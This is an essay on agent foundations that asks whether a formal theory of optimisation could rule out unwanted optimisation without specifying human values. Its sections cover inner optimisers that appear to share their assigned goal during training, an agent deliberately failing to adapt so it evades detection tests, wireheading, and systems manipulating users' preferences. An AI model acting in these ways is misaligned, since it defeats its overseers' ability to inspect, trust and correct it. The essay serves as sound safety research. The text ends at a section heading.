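# Can a formal theory of optimisation and agency rule out unwanted optimisation without specifying what is wanted?

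## What the question asks

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety, look for a mathematical account of agents, meaning systems that form a picture of the world and choose actions to bring about some results rather than others. They work mostly with definitions and theorems and seldom run experiments. The field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and now also includes small groups and independent researchers.

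Some of these researchers hope that the theory will one day yield a theorem guaranteeing that, under stated assumptions, a system lacks a stated bad property or keeps it within a bound. They would most like to exclude unwanted optimisation. Such a guarantee is attractive because nobody would first have to write down what human beings value, which looks extremely hard. Critics answer that "unwanted" has no meaning until someone says what people want. Both the hope and the objection depend a good deal on what "unwanted" and "specifying what is wanted" mean.

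### Why the theory should come first

Researchers in the field think AI systems may become far better than people at steering events, and they doubt that anyone could repair a serious mistake in the first such system. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, argues in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that theory matters more here than in most sciences because there may be only one chance to get such a system right.

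Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, use chess to argue for a general theory of intelligent systems. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows of necessity and no chess move does. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play by describing an ideal player that searches a tree of moves and replies. No program searches the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut deserves trust. Soares and Fallenstein also distrust testing on its own. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported on a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects designs) given the task of making an oscillator. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only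 the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this.

The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* ties the same hope to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. Suppose engineers worry that a device leaks secrets by radio. They could ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever eavesdropper could still recover something from subtler statistics. Ensuring zero mutual information, a quantity that measures statistical dependence of every kind, would stop any eavesdropper from learning anything from the leak. Researchers in the field want definitions of "optimiser" and "goal" that hold up equally well under optimisation.

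It does not have them yet, and some readers doubt that it ever will. Altair wrote in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he could hardly see how experiments would bear on his work. A reply beneath the essay objected that mathematics nobody checks against real systems may be consistent and still describe nothing. Computation, the field's favourite precedent, may be an unusually tidy case. This matters for guarantees because a theorem about ideal agents does not apply to a machine that does not resemble one.

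### Goals, optimisers and inner optimisers

Optimisation is a process that reliably moves the world into a small set of outcomes from a wide range of starting points. A ball in a valley is a minimal case, because it ends at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts. According to *Optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, researchers do not agree on an exact definition, and there are several competing formal measures. An optimiser is the part of the world that does the steering, if such a part can be identified. In a heated room, it would be the thermostat together with its heater.

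A goal is whatever the optimiser steers towards. The usual way to make a goal precise is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. When an agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it weighs each outcome's number by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the outcomes, and EU is expected utility. If utility is the number of paperclips, an action with a 90% chance of adding ten paperclips raises expected utility by 9, and one with a 50% chance of adding thirty raises it by 15, so the agent takes the second. The formula does not restrict what U can measure.

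In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe most optimisation as some variant of searching a space of options for one that scores highly. They explain that this picture is too simple because it treats the agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game's world and acts on it through a controller. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and they think nobody can yet say properly what optimisation is for such an agent, even in theory.

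These researchers worry more about agents than about balls rolling into valleys because an agent that searches through possible plans can aim at anything its model of the world can represent, as Dovetail's *Agents are dangerous* explains. That may come to include the agent's own design.

An inner optimiser is a part of a system that itself optimises, possibly for something other than the system's assigned goal. In the standard analogy, natural selection favoured whatever led to more offspring and produced human beings, who pursue many things and use contraception. An engineer who searches a very large space of programs for one that performs well may likewise find one that does its own searching. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an inner optimiser with a different goal would have a reason to appear to share the system's assigned goal, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence that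 no such optimiser is present.

### Why ability does not settle the goal

The orthogonality thesis is the standard reason for doubting that a sufficiently capable system would work out what people object to and then refrain from it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it as the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on its final goal, so that nearly every combination of the two is possible in principle. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and he warns that a possible combination may not be easy to build.

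In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. On the weak form, for any goal that is computationally tractable, some possible agent has that goal. On the strong form, such an agent also needs no special twist or handicap. Making paperclips for their own sake is no harder a problem than making them for pay. Neither form predicts what engineers will build. Someone who believes that anyone who understands what is right is moved by it has to dispute some part of this, for instance by denying that the paperclip maker really understands what is right. Bostrom answers that an agent might lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires and still plan superbly.

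If the thesis is right, making a machine more capable will not give it a goal that its makers failed to specify. Soares and Fallenstein note that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not stop using contraceptives as a result. A machine could likewise know exactly what its makers meant and keep doing something else.

Bostrom also claims that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek survival, resources and the like, because these are useful for a wide range of goals. He calls this instrumental convergence, and it is why many in the field expect a wrong goal to be dangerous and not merely useless. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of this claim in the leading arguments that AI systems will seek power. If he is right, the guarantee is less urgent, but it is just as unclear whether anyone could state it without an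 account of human values.

### What "unwanted" can mean

If a system is given the task of finding a cure for cancer, its optimisation might be unwanted because the results are **bad by human lights**. Soares and Fallenstein describe a machine that steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. It is doing its assigned task, perhaps very well, but people would reject the results. This is the full sense of "unwanted", and the one meant when "unwanted optimisation" appears without qualification.

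The optimisation might instead be **off-task**, aimed at something other than the assigned goal. For example, training might produce an inner optimiser that pursues high scores in simulated drug trials, whether or not patients recover. *Why Agent Foundations?* suggests that, with good enough definitions, researchers could inspect a trained system for such an optimiser. They would have to compare its goal with the assigned one, but would not have to approve of either, so a machine assigned to make nerve gas would pass if it did so faithfully.

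The essay describes an inner goal very different from what "we intended", but the intended goal is not always the assigned one. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that a machine will act as programmed, but the program may match human intentions poorly. A test that compares the inner goal with the intended one therefore still depends on what humans want.

Or the optimisation might go **over the limit**, by being stronger or wider-reaching than a stated bound. Altair asks whether powerful optimising systems could have an inherently limited domain, and compares optimisation to potential energy, which engineers can at least in theory contain. If the cancer system is limited to the laboratory's own computers, it breaks the limit by renting a server elsewhere, even if the results are good, but not by designing a poison on the laboratory's computers and recommending it as a medicine.

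### What "specifying what is wanted" can mean

The most demanding kind of value specification is a complete utility function that ranks all outcomes as the people concerned would. Hardly anyone proposes to write one by hand; Soares and Fallenstein call writing out the operators' full intentions "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks.

Learning a model of preferences requires less of people. They supply examples or judgements, and the system infers what they care about. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out a research programme of this type, aimed at building agents that behave as their users intend. The system can learn the wrong thing in ways the examples do not reveal. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, the trainers label happy people good and needlessly suffering people bad, and the simplest rule that fits these labels also classifies animatronic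 figures that imitate happiness as good.

A pointer identifies where to find out what is wanted, for instance by naming the people the system is to obey, without describing what is wanted. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown and not working against it, is closely related. A pointer can be very short, but the system receives information about what people want later, with each instruction and correction, so the pointer's length is a poor guide to how much the system ends up drawing on human judgement.

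The least demanding kind is a safe reference. One version is a baseline, the state or course of events against which someone measures a system's effects, such as the world as it is now. Another is a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that designers consider fairly safe, such as what a person would usually do. Neither states what anyone wants. But somebody chose the reference because people can live with it, and people have long arranged the present world and their own habits to suit themselves. Much of the dispute is about how far such a choice amounts to saying what people want.

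These kinds run from strong to weak, and the weaker the kind a theory claims to do without, the larger the claim. Doing without a complete utility function is a modest claim compared with the very large one of doing without even a safe reference.

The answer to the title question depends on what counts as "unwanted" and what counts as "specifying what is wanted". Ruling out off-task optimisation without a utility function for human values looks possible in principle, given a definition of "goal" that allows the system's goal to be compared with its task, but the result would not show whether the task was a decent one. A theorem that optimisation stays under a limit might also make no mention of human wants, though someone would need reasons for choosing that limit. If "unwanted" means bad by human standards, the answer depends on the kind of specification. A designer who relies on obedience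 avoids writing out values, but a critic can fairly reply that the people giving the orders supply them. The standing objection is strongest against the version that allows no utility function, learned model, pointer or safe reference.

### Value-laden and value-neutral

Much of the argument is about which categories one can define without knowing what people care about. The entry *Value-laden* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a category value-laden when an agent would need a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires to draw the category's boundary reliably.

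The entry's main example is again a cancer cure, this time one that should have no important side effects. A 5% rise in the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone probably would not matter much, but most people would think a 5% rise in serotonin mattered a great deal if it markedly changed the patient's emotional state. A system with an excellent model of human biology could predict both changes and their effects on the body and mood, but it could not tell from the biology alone which one people would call important.

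A definition or test is value-neutral when it gives the same result whatever people want. "Did the level of any substance in the blood change by more than 4%?" is a value-neutral test, and it flags both the hormone and the serotonin. Arbital suggests that a broad category such as "any impact" may be simpler to convey than "bad impact", even though it includes many impacts that nobody minds. Zero mutual information is also value-neutral, because it protects every signal inside the device, regardless of which ones the owner wants kept secret. The owner's wants played a part earlier, when somebody decided to prevent leaks.

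Some categories that seem purely factual depend on what people value. An example on Arbital describes programmers who train a system to recognise persons, using Alice and Bob as positive examples and rocks and shoes as negative ones, without considering a cryonically frozen brain. By most physical measures, the brain is closer to the rock. We can conclude that it should still be treated carefully only if we know what people care about and why.

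### The division in the 2014 agenda

The hope of handling safety apart from values has a clear precursor in the research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI, which MIRI announced in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. They divided the problem into three parts. The first, highly reliable agent design, is the search for an architecture that dependably pursues whatever goals its makers give it. The second, error tolerance, covers designs that remain safe to correct when the makers have got something wrong, including both corrigibility and the attempt to give a system a "low impact" on the world. The third is getting the right goals into the system. This part is headed "The Value Learning Problem" in the December text and "Value Specification" in the revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

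Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a reliable, error-tolerant design does not guarantee a good result, because the effects still depend on the system's goals. Their division does suggest, though, that researchers can make progress on reliability and error tolerance before settling the question of values. Taylor and colleagues (2016), who used the terms "value specification" and "error tolerance" in a later agenda on machine learning, conceded that the line between them "can be blurry", since people's wish to be safe from their own programming mistakes is itself one of their values. The standing objection to separating them is that if nobody can say what counts as an error, or as a low impact, without saying what people care about, then work on error tolerance needs at least some of the value specification that the agenda listed separately.

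## The argument that excluding the unwanted requires knowing the wanted

Critics have at least four separate reasons to think that excluding unwanted optimisation requires information about what people want. The reasons concern which effects count as large, what a reward means in a new situation, how much behaviour reveals about preferences, and whether a test that ignores the content of outcomes can tell good ones from bad. A reply that succeeds against one reason often doesn't answer the others.

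### Large effects and dangerous effects

Some researchers hope to solve the problem in two stages, first learning how to make a powerful system do anything at all safely, and then directing it at human values. In 2021 Stuart Armstrong argued that finishing the first stage already requires bringing in human values.

His test case is a task Yudkowsky proposed, in which a very capable system must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not of molecules, without killing everyone on Earth as a side effect. Nobody can make such copies today, so success would show that the system is powerful. It would also show that the system did the task as its makers meant it, without exploiting some odd reading of "strawberry", and that it didn't rebuild the world to do so, though it could have. The makers could then add human values, perhaps by telling the system to work out and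 act on what a group of moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

Armstrong accepts that a system which did all this would most likely be aligned, setting aside one that is only biding its time and one that works inside a sealed box with all its materials to hand. He doubts that any other system could manage the task without knowing what people value. Such a system cannot avoid affecting the world, if only by disturbing the air and so eventually the weather. It may also order supplies, and people will behave differently once they know it exists. It can therefore aim only to avoid large or dangerous effects, and Armstrong holds that human values define both "large" and "dangerous".

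Suppose the system works out that its actions have slightly shifted the balance of the Earth, and that over a billion years this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets. Measured by mass displaced, this effect is enormous and killing every human being is trivial by comparison, because all living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. A system that ranked effects by mass would kill everybody if that helped it to correct the orbits.

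Other physical measures do little better. People hardly care about many very large effects, such as a different sequence of weather or different children being born because different couples met, but they care intensely about some physically small ones, such as whether someone makes a key invention or whether an idea survives. Even cleaning up afterwards involves judging what people care about. If the system builds swarms of tiny robots to gather its materials, then once the strawberries are on the plate it must decide whether to leave the robots for people to use, and for which people.

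One reader objected that people do care about the weather and leave it to luck because they cannot control it. A person who switches on a fan to blow an apple off a table does not know that the moving air might eventually steer a hurricane, but a system that could predict this would have to consider it. Armstrong answered that people are mostly indifferent to changes that preserve the general pattern, such as the same weather six days later. The objection probably helps Armstrong's case, because a system that predicts more has more effects to judge, and "the same general pattern" is itself a value-laden category.

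Another reader suggested that recognising a morally neutral effect may be easier than recognising an improvement, so a system limited to neutral effects would need less knowledge. Armstrong replied that most actions have both good and bad effects, and the system has to weigh them to tell whether the result is acceptable. A designer could avoid the weighing by forbidding any noticeable effect, a rule that mentions no values. But if the limits are tight, the system can do almost nothing, and if they are loose enough to allow for the weather, they may also allow disasters. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, has similarly argued that an impact measure can hardly be safe, useful and independent of human values at the same time.

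In the best reply to Armstrong, Shah and Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, accepted that a safe system must have some information about human values but denied that it must have nearly all of it. Armstrong's examples do not settle how much it needs, but they make it very hard to believe that a powerful system acting freely in the world could be made safe using physical quantities alone. Armstrong excludes systems in sealed boxes from the start, so he has not shown that a theorem guaranteeing that optimisation stays inside a fixed domain is impossible.

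### What a reward means outside training

Matthew Barnett argued in 2020 that civilisations with different values could not use the same solution to inner alignment, the task of training a system to really pursue whatever reward its makers chose. The task seems independent of values, since an alien civilisation with quite different tastes would face it too. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Barnett's reason is that training supplies the reward only for the situations that occur in training, which is too little to identify the reward function.

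A reward function assigns a number to every combination of situation and action. During training, the system learns some of these numbers. Once in use, it encounters new situations and must extrapolate, because many reward functions give the same numbers for the training situations but different numbers for the new ones.

Barnett's example is a lunar lander that learns in a simulator to set down on a landing pad. Every pad in the simulator is red and stands between flags, and no other ground has either feature. Landing on red ground and landing between the flags therefore earn the same reward throughout training. On the real Moon there is a distant crater with red ground and no flags, and the lander may fly past the pad and land in the crater, which is consistent with what it was rewarded for. People would say it was meant to land between the flags, because flags fit their idea of a landing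 pad and the colour does not, but the training rewards fit both goals equally well.

Preferring the simplest rule that fits may not solve this problem, because "land on red ground" may well be simpler than the intended rule. Barnett points out that simplicity depends on the language in which one writes the rule, and that nobody can compute some of the standard measures of it. He also thinks values enter when people decide which failures matter. A lander that skilfully pursues the wrong target is far worse than one that crashes. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has made a similar distinction for self-driving cars, where the user might regard a crash as tragic but acceptable and an attempt to hide it as unacceptable. Barnett cannot see how a system could make such distinctions without inferring what people value.

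If Barnett is right, the difficulty extends to off-task optimisation, which looked like the easiest kind to exclude without values. Excluding it requires an assigned goal to compare the system's goal with. If the makers convey that goal only through a finite set of rewards, either rule for the lander could equally be the goal they assigned. In a later essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett paraphrases a view that learning to point an AI in any chosen direction is about 99% of the problem, and choosing the right values is the remaining 1%. His 2020 argument implies that nobody can fully solve the first part while knowing nothing about the second.

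Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a system that could learn the wrong rule from human labels. The system builds a model of the physical world, and people label some of the situations in it as successful bridge-building. The system then looks for a rule that matches the labels. The intended rule is about bridges. A rival rule covers exactly the situations that people labelled as bridge-building in the training set, so it always fits the labels at least as well as the intended rule, and it fits better if someone mislabelled a situation. More examples cannot rule it out, because it matches whatever labels people give them. Demski tentatively suggests asking people about invented cases, including imaginary worlds where bridges exist and nobody is labelling them. That may work, but it relies on more human judgement.

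Alex Turner, who was then developing an impact measure, warned against concluding too quickly that a problem needs information about values. Framing a problem differently may remove the need for a list of bad things, even if a description such as "avoid all these bad things we don't like" seems to require one. He proposed testing any argument that a problem needs information about values by asking whether it would also show that the easy problem of wireheading needs it.

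Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal. Suppose a lander gets one point for each good landing and could rewire its counter to read 1,000. If it chooses actions by predicting the counter's reading, it will rewire the counter. Demski describes a neater solution than trying to list and punish every form of tampering, which would seem to require a full account of what the makers object to. The system applies its present reward function directly to each imagined future. A future with a rewired counter and no landings scores zero, so the system has no reason to tamper. This works whatever the function rewards, including paperclips, and doesn't require anyone to specify which interference people would mind.

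Turner's check shows that an argument like Barnett's needs more than the observation that people find some failures worse than others. But it does not refute the lander example. The solution to wireheading assumes that the makers already have a function that scores every imagined future, while Barnett's lander has only a sample of scores.

Another reader questioned whether that has to be so. Suppose the makers wrote the reward function as computer code. To keep the lander from coming down on an astronaut in a blue spacesuit, they added a line that gives −10 whenever there is a blue pixel below the craft. Nothing blue appears in training. A system that learns only from the rewards it receives will never learn this rule. One that can read the code will discover the rule but may not follow it. A third design proposes an action, predicts what the screen would then show, runs the code on the predicted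 image and shuts itself down if the score is negative. It avoids the astronaut without having been trained to do so.

The reply succeeds for any reward that people can write out in full. A theorem might still show, without mentioning human values, that a system faithfully pursues whatever function it receives. But the makers wrote −10 because they care about astronauts, while the code protects only blue pixels, so it would not save an astronaut in a white suit. For goals that nobody can write out, such as being helpful, the makers have to rely on examples, and Barnett's argument applies again. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed that some further information has to produce the right extrapolation, but suggested that it might be something like corrigibility. He added that whether this counts as information about "values" depends on what one means by the word.

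### What behaviour leaves undecided

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observers cannot infer people's preferences from their behaviour without further assumptions. A system with too few labels and rewards therefore cannot supply the rest just by watching people. This matters for a theory of agency, since the theory is supposed to explain how to recognise a goal from the outside.

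The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R measures how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases, oversights and bad habits. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy when p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, the paper assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further watching would add nothing.

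For every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove this, choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. This can lead a system to perform badly in practice. They draw on a result by Everitt and colleagues about the gap between the best achievable score and the score a system gets. Whatever the system does, some reward function that it cannot rule out makes this gap at least half as large as the largest gap possible.

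This problem is familiar in science, where countless theories fit any set of data and scientists choose a simple one. The paper's main result is that simplicity does not help here. The paper defines the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An appendix gives an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with the two remaining tens, one of 990 possible two-card hands, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which lets the cards decide who wins, rather than folding, which would give Bob the money.

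| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win the money | Judges from the cards that she will probably win |
| To flatter Bob by losing to him | Judges from his confidence that he will probably win |
| Nothing: calling and folding are both worth 0 | Always calls |
| To call: calling is worth 1, folding 0 | Takes the action worth most to her |
| Not to call: calling is worth −1, folding 0 | Takes the action worth least to her |

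Every row predicts that she calls. In the first two, which come from the appendix, she wants opposite things. The last three use the paper's general recipes for building a pair from the person's behaviour alone. These pairs are absurd as accounts of a human being, but in any reasonable programming language they are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, and a few more lines of program turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs.

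The same reasoning produces a reversed version of the true account. If we start with the pair that correctly describes Alice, reverse all her wants, and replace her planner with one that treats every reward as its negative, the two changes cancel. Her behaviour stays the same, and the new program is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

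They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they give arguments for this but no proof. A full account of a person's biases would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgements may change with the order of the questions. It would be surprising if a short program could recover all this from behaviour. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one that gives the true pair the shortest description, but nobody has an exact definition of "reasonable".

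This ambiguity affects attempts to define manipulation, which is presumably one kind of optimisation people want to exclude. Suppose that an advertisement changes what a person buys. Her behaviour fits both the view that she is rational and now wants the product, and the view that her wants are unchanged and the advertiser has bypassed her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. Nobody can apply this definition without first settling what her reward function is. The definition also has no natural zero point, because a system that merely fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her preferences.

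Being nearly certain of her real wants may not be enough. Suppose a system is 99% confident that her old wants are her real ones, and leaving her alone scores 10 on them. It could instead change her in a way that scores 9.5 on her old wants and 100 on a set of new wants, which it gives a 1% chance of being her real ones. Overriding her then has an expected score of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, so the system prefers it.

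Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a system could infer what people want from data if it were given a minimal set of what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share such assumptions, because they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. The set could turn out to be quite small. Looking inside the person might also help. If Alice were a program that estimated her chances from the cards and called when they exceeded one half, one would say that she wanted the money. But that conclusion holds only if the part labelled as an estimate of her chances really is one, and the parts of a brain are not labelled. *The Pointers Problem* questions the whole approach, because it may be a mistake to split people into a utility function, a set of beliefs and a model of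 their irrationality.

The theorem has limited bearing on a guarantee that doesn't specify values, because it applies only to systems that try to learn preferences. But it does rule out one solution to the earlier difficulties, which is to let the system infer the missing information from facts about behaviour alone. The system also needs normative assumptions, and even a short list of these is information about what people want that somebody has to supply.

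### Swapping the labels on outcomes

An argument from symmetry is more general, since it does not depend on how a system learns. It is a reconstruction, not taken from a published author, though Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair is closely related. Suppose a theory supplies a test for dangerous optimisation that takes an agent's probability of bringing about each outcome and returns a pass or a fail. To keep human wants out of the test entirely, the designers require that the result stay the same when they swap the names of the outcomes. The test can then measure how sharply an agent concentrates on some outcome, but it cannot take into account which outcome that is.

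Let there be three outcomes for a patient: a cure, a fatal poisoning and no change. One natural measure of steering is the amount by which an agent reduces uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, where each bit corresponds to halving the number of equally likely possibilities:

Steering = log₂ 3 + Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each outcome, and the sum runs over all three. An agent that leaves them equally likely scores zero, and one that makes a single outcome certain scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

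| Agent | Cure | Poisoning | No change | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.42 bits |
| Poisoner | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.42 bits |
| Bungler | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.01 bits |

Swapping the words "cure" and "poisoning" turns the healer's row into the poisoner's. Since the swap cannot change the verdict, the test must pass both or fail both. The same is true of every test of this type, however sophisticated, and for any number of outcomes. If "unwanted" means bad by human standards, no such test can detect unwanted optimisation.

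This result is narrower than it may seem, because the test can still exclude whole classes of agent. A theorem might show that a system never steers by more than k bits, which would exclude strong poisoners along with strong healers. People might accept losing the healers, particularly if they were very afraid of the poisoners, but they would need to choose k carefully. With three outcomes, a one-bit limit still admits an agent that poisons the patient 89% of the time and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two outcomes.

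The division into outcomes matters just as much. Suppose the designers count a hundred kinds of fatal poisoning separately, but only one kind of cure and one of no change, for 102 outcomes in total. An agent that always cures the patient steers by log₂ 102, about 6.7 bits. An agent that always poisons him, choosing evenly among the hundred kinds, steers by only 0.03 bits. A one-bit limit would therefore forbid the agent that cures and permit the one that poisons. The formula for steering still contains no human wants, but whoever lists the outcomes can introduce them, perhaps without noticing.

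A more hopeful reply is that real environments are not symmetric. A cured patient can fall ill again or be poisoned, but a dead patient stays dead. Suppose a test counts how many of the three outcomes remain possible afterwards. All three remain possible after a cure or no change, but only one after a fatal poisoning. The test can therefore fail the poisoner and pass the healer without any information about what people want. The argument from symmetry does not apply to this test, because exchanging the names does not make death reversible. Nor does it apply to the 4% test on blood substances, because new names do not change the physical differences.

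These differences alone do not show what people want. People would welcome wiping out a disease for good, though it is irreversible, and would dread a year of severe pain even if it left no lasting damage. A theory could also identify states that end an agent, such as a machine being permanently off, without knowing anyone's preferences, because the agent can do nothing further. But a rule that protected every agent from such states would protect a machine from its operators as well as a patient from death, so somebody has to specify whose options the rule should preserve.

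A reference, such as what doctors usually do, can also break the symmetry between the healer and the poisoner. By that standard, the healer looks fairly ordinary and the poisoner extremely unusual, because doctors often cure patients and very rarely poison them. The designers don't need to list good and bad outcomes, because doctors' habits already reflect what their patients want.

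## Excluding optimisers by their structure

Designers can avoid judging outcomes by examining a system's structure instead. If a theory could recognise optimisation wherever it occurs, engineers could find every optimiser in a design and show that it contains only those they meant to build. They would not have to decide whether a hidden optimiser's goal was good or bad, because they would reject any design that contained one. By the argument from symmetry, this test cannot distinguish a system built to heal from one built to poison, so it mainly applies to off-task optimisation. It also requires a definition of "optimiser" that inspectors can apply without already knowing the goal, and the available definitions differ a good deal in this respect.

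### Judging by results

Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then find the share that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved:

Optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high)

If the share is 1 in 1,024, the agent scores 10 bits, because halving the field ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it.

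The measure requires a ranking of outcomes, though not necessarily a human one. An outcome that scores 10 bits as the agent's favourite scores zero if the ranking is reversed, because every outcome then ranks at least as high. For a chess program, we know the aim and therefore which ranking to use. An inspector looking for hidden optimisers doesn't know the ranking, and if he may choose any ranking, he can put whatever happened at the top. A stone that rolls into one of 1,024 hollows would then also score 10 bits.

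Alex Flint's definition, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), does not refer to preferences. He calls a physical system an optimising system if it tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points (the basin of attraction), even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved. If builders are sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, the contents of the chamber will tend towards a finished house. If somebody takes down a wall at night, the builders will put it back in the morning. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one of them changes where they come to rest.

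Flint also gives a short computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421. The printed program's basin is smaller than the one Flint describes, which is every number the computer can represent. A guess of −1 leads to −1.41421, and a guess of 100 makes the later guesses grow without limit. As Flint notes elsewhere in the essay, every basin has an edge, so a finding about where a system ends up holds only inside that edge.

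An observer can apply this definition without specifying a goal, by starting the system from many places, disturbing it and seeing where it ends up. But the definition is broad enough to include a ball in a valley and a growing tree, so Flint adds distinctions of degree. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball and valley alone. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory would also give it a different target. No change that small would redirect the ball, and redirecting a tree would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

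Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts that balls in valleys are optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class. It also gives the example of a bottle cap, which a good definition should exclude. Putting the cap on greatly reduces the number of places the water can later be, but few people would call the cap an optimiser. Flint's requirement of a wide basin probably excludes it, because water already outside the bottle does not return.

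### Judging by adaptation

Flint's definition does not identify which part of an optimising system is the agent. This is the main question of *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will stop the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

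Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse chooses a side and reaches it with probability 0.75; otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and by going left 30%. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse learns this over many trials, it starts going left. It would also switch sides if they changed the ice so that the mouse usually slipped to the side it didn't choose.

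Further experiments show what the mouse is after. If the experimenters stop its position from affecting whether it eats the cheese, the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. If they remove all the effects of its choice and it also stops responding to changes in the cheese, it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences. The experimenters therefore learn the goal from the procedure and don't have to specify it beforehand, although they must list the variables, including the cheese, before they begin.

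Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the procedure finds every decision and every goal and matches them to the right agents. The two most demanding assumptions are that every agent always makes its best choice, whatever the experimenters change, and that the experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but may raise false alarms. An inspector could tolerate false alarms, but missing an agent is worse, and this can happen if nobody listed the variable the agent cares about or if the agent had no chance to learn of the change. An inner optimiser that recognised the experiment might also deliberately fail to adapt. The proof excludes this possibility by assuming that agents make the best choices within the experimenters' model.

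Kenton and colleagues tried the method on worked examples, not on trained systems. One example is a recommender that might push users towards extreme views because that would make their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. They judged this design safe because, in their diagram, the recommender could gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But the diagram left out where the user model came from, and the design's safety depended on that. Engineers commonly build such a model from past clicks. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change the predicted clicks, and so the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender may therefore be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

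The definition makes certification awkward. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat does not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. A frozen policy that had learned to grab resources everywhere could therefore pass as free of agents, provided it would keep grabbing them after they stopped being useful. Kenton and colleagues think an inspector should often include the process that created the system, but then every system produced by reinforcement learning would fail, including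 the ones people want.

### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

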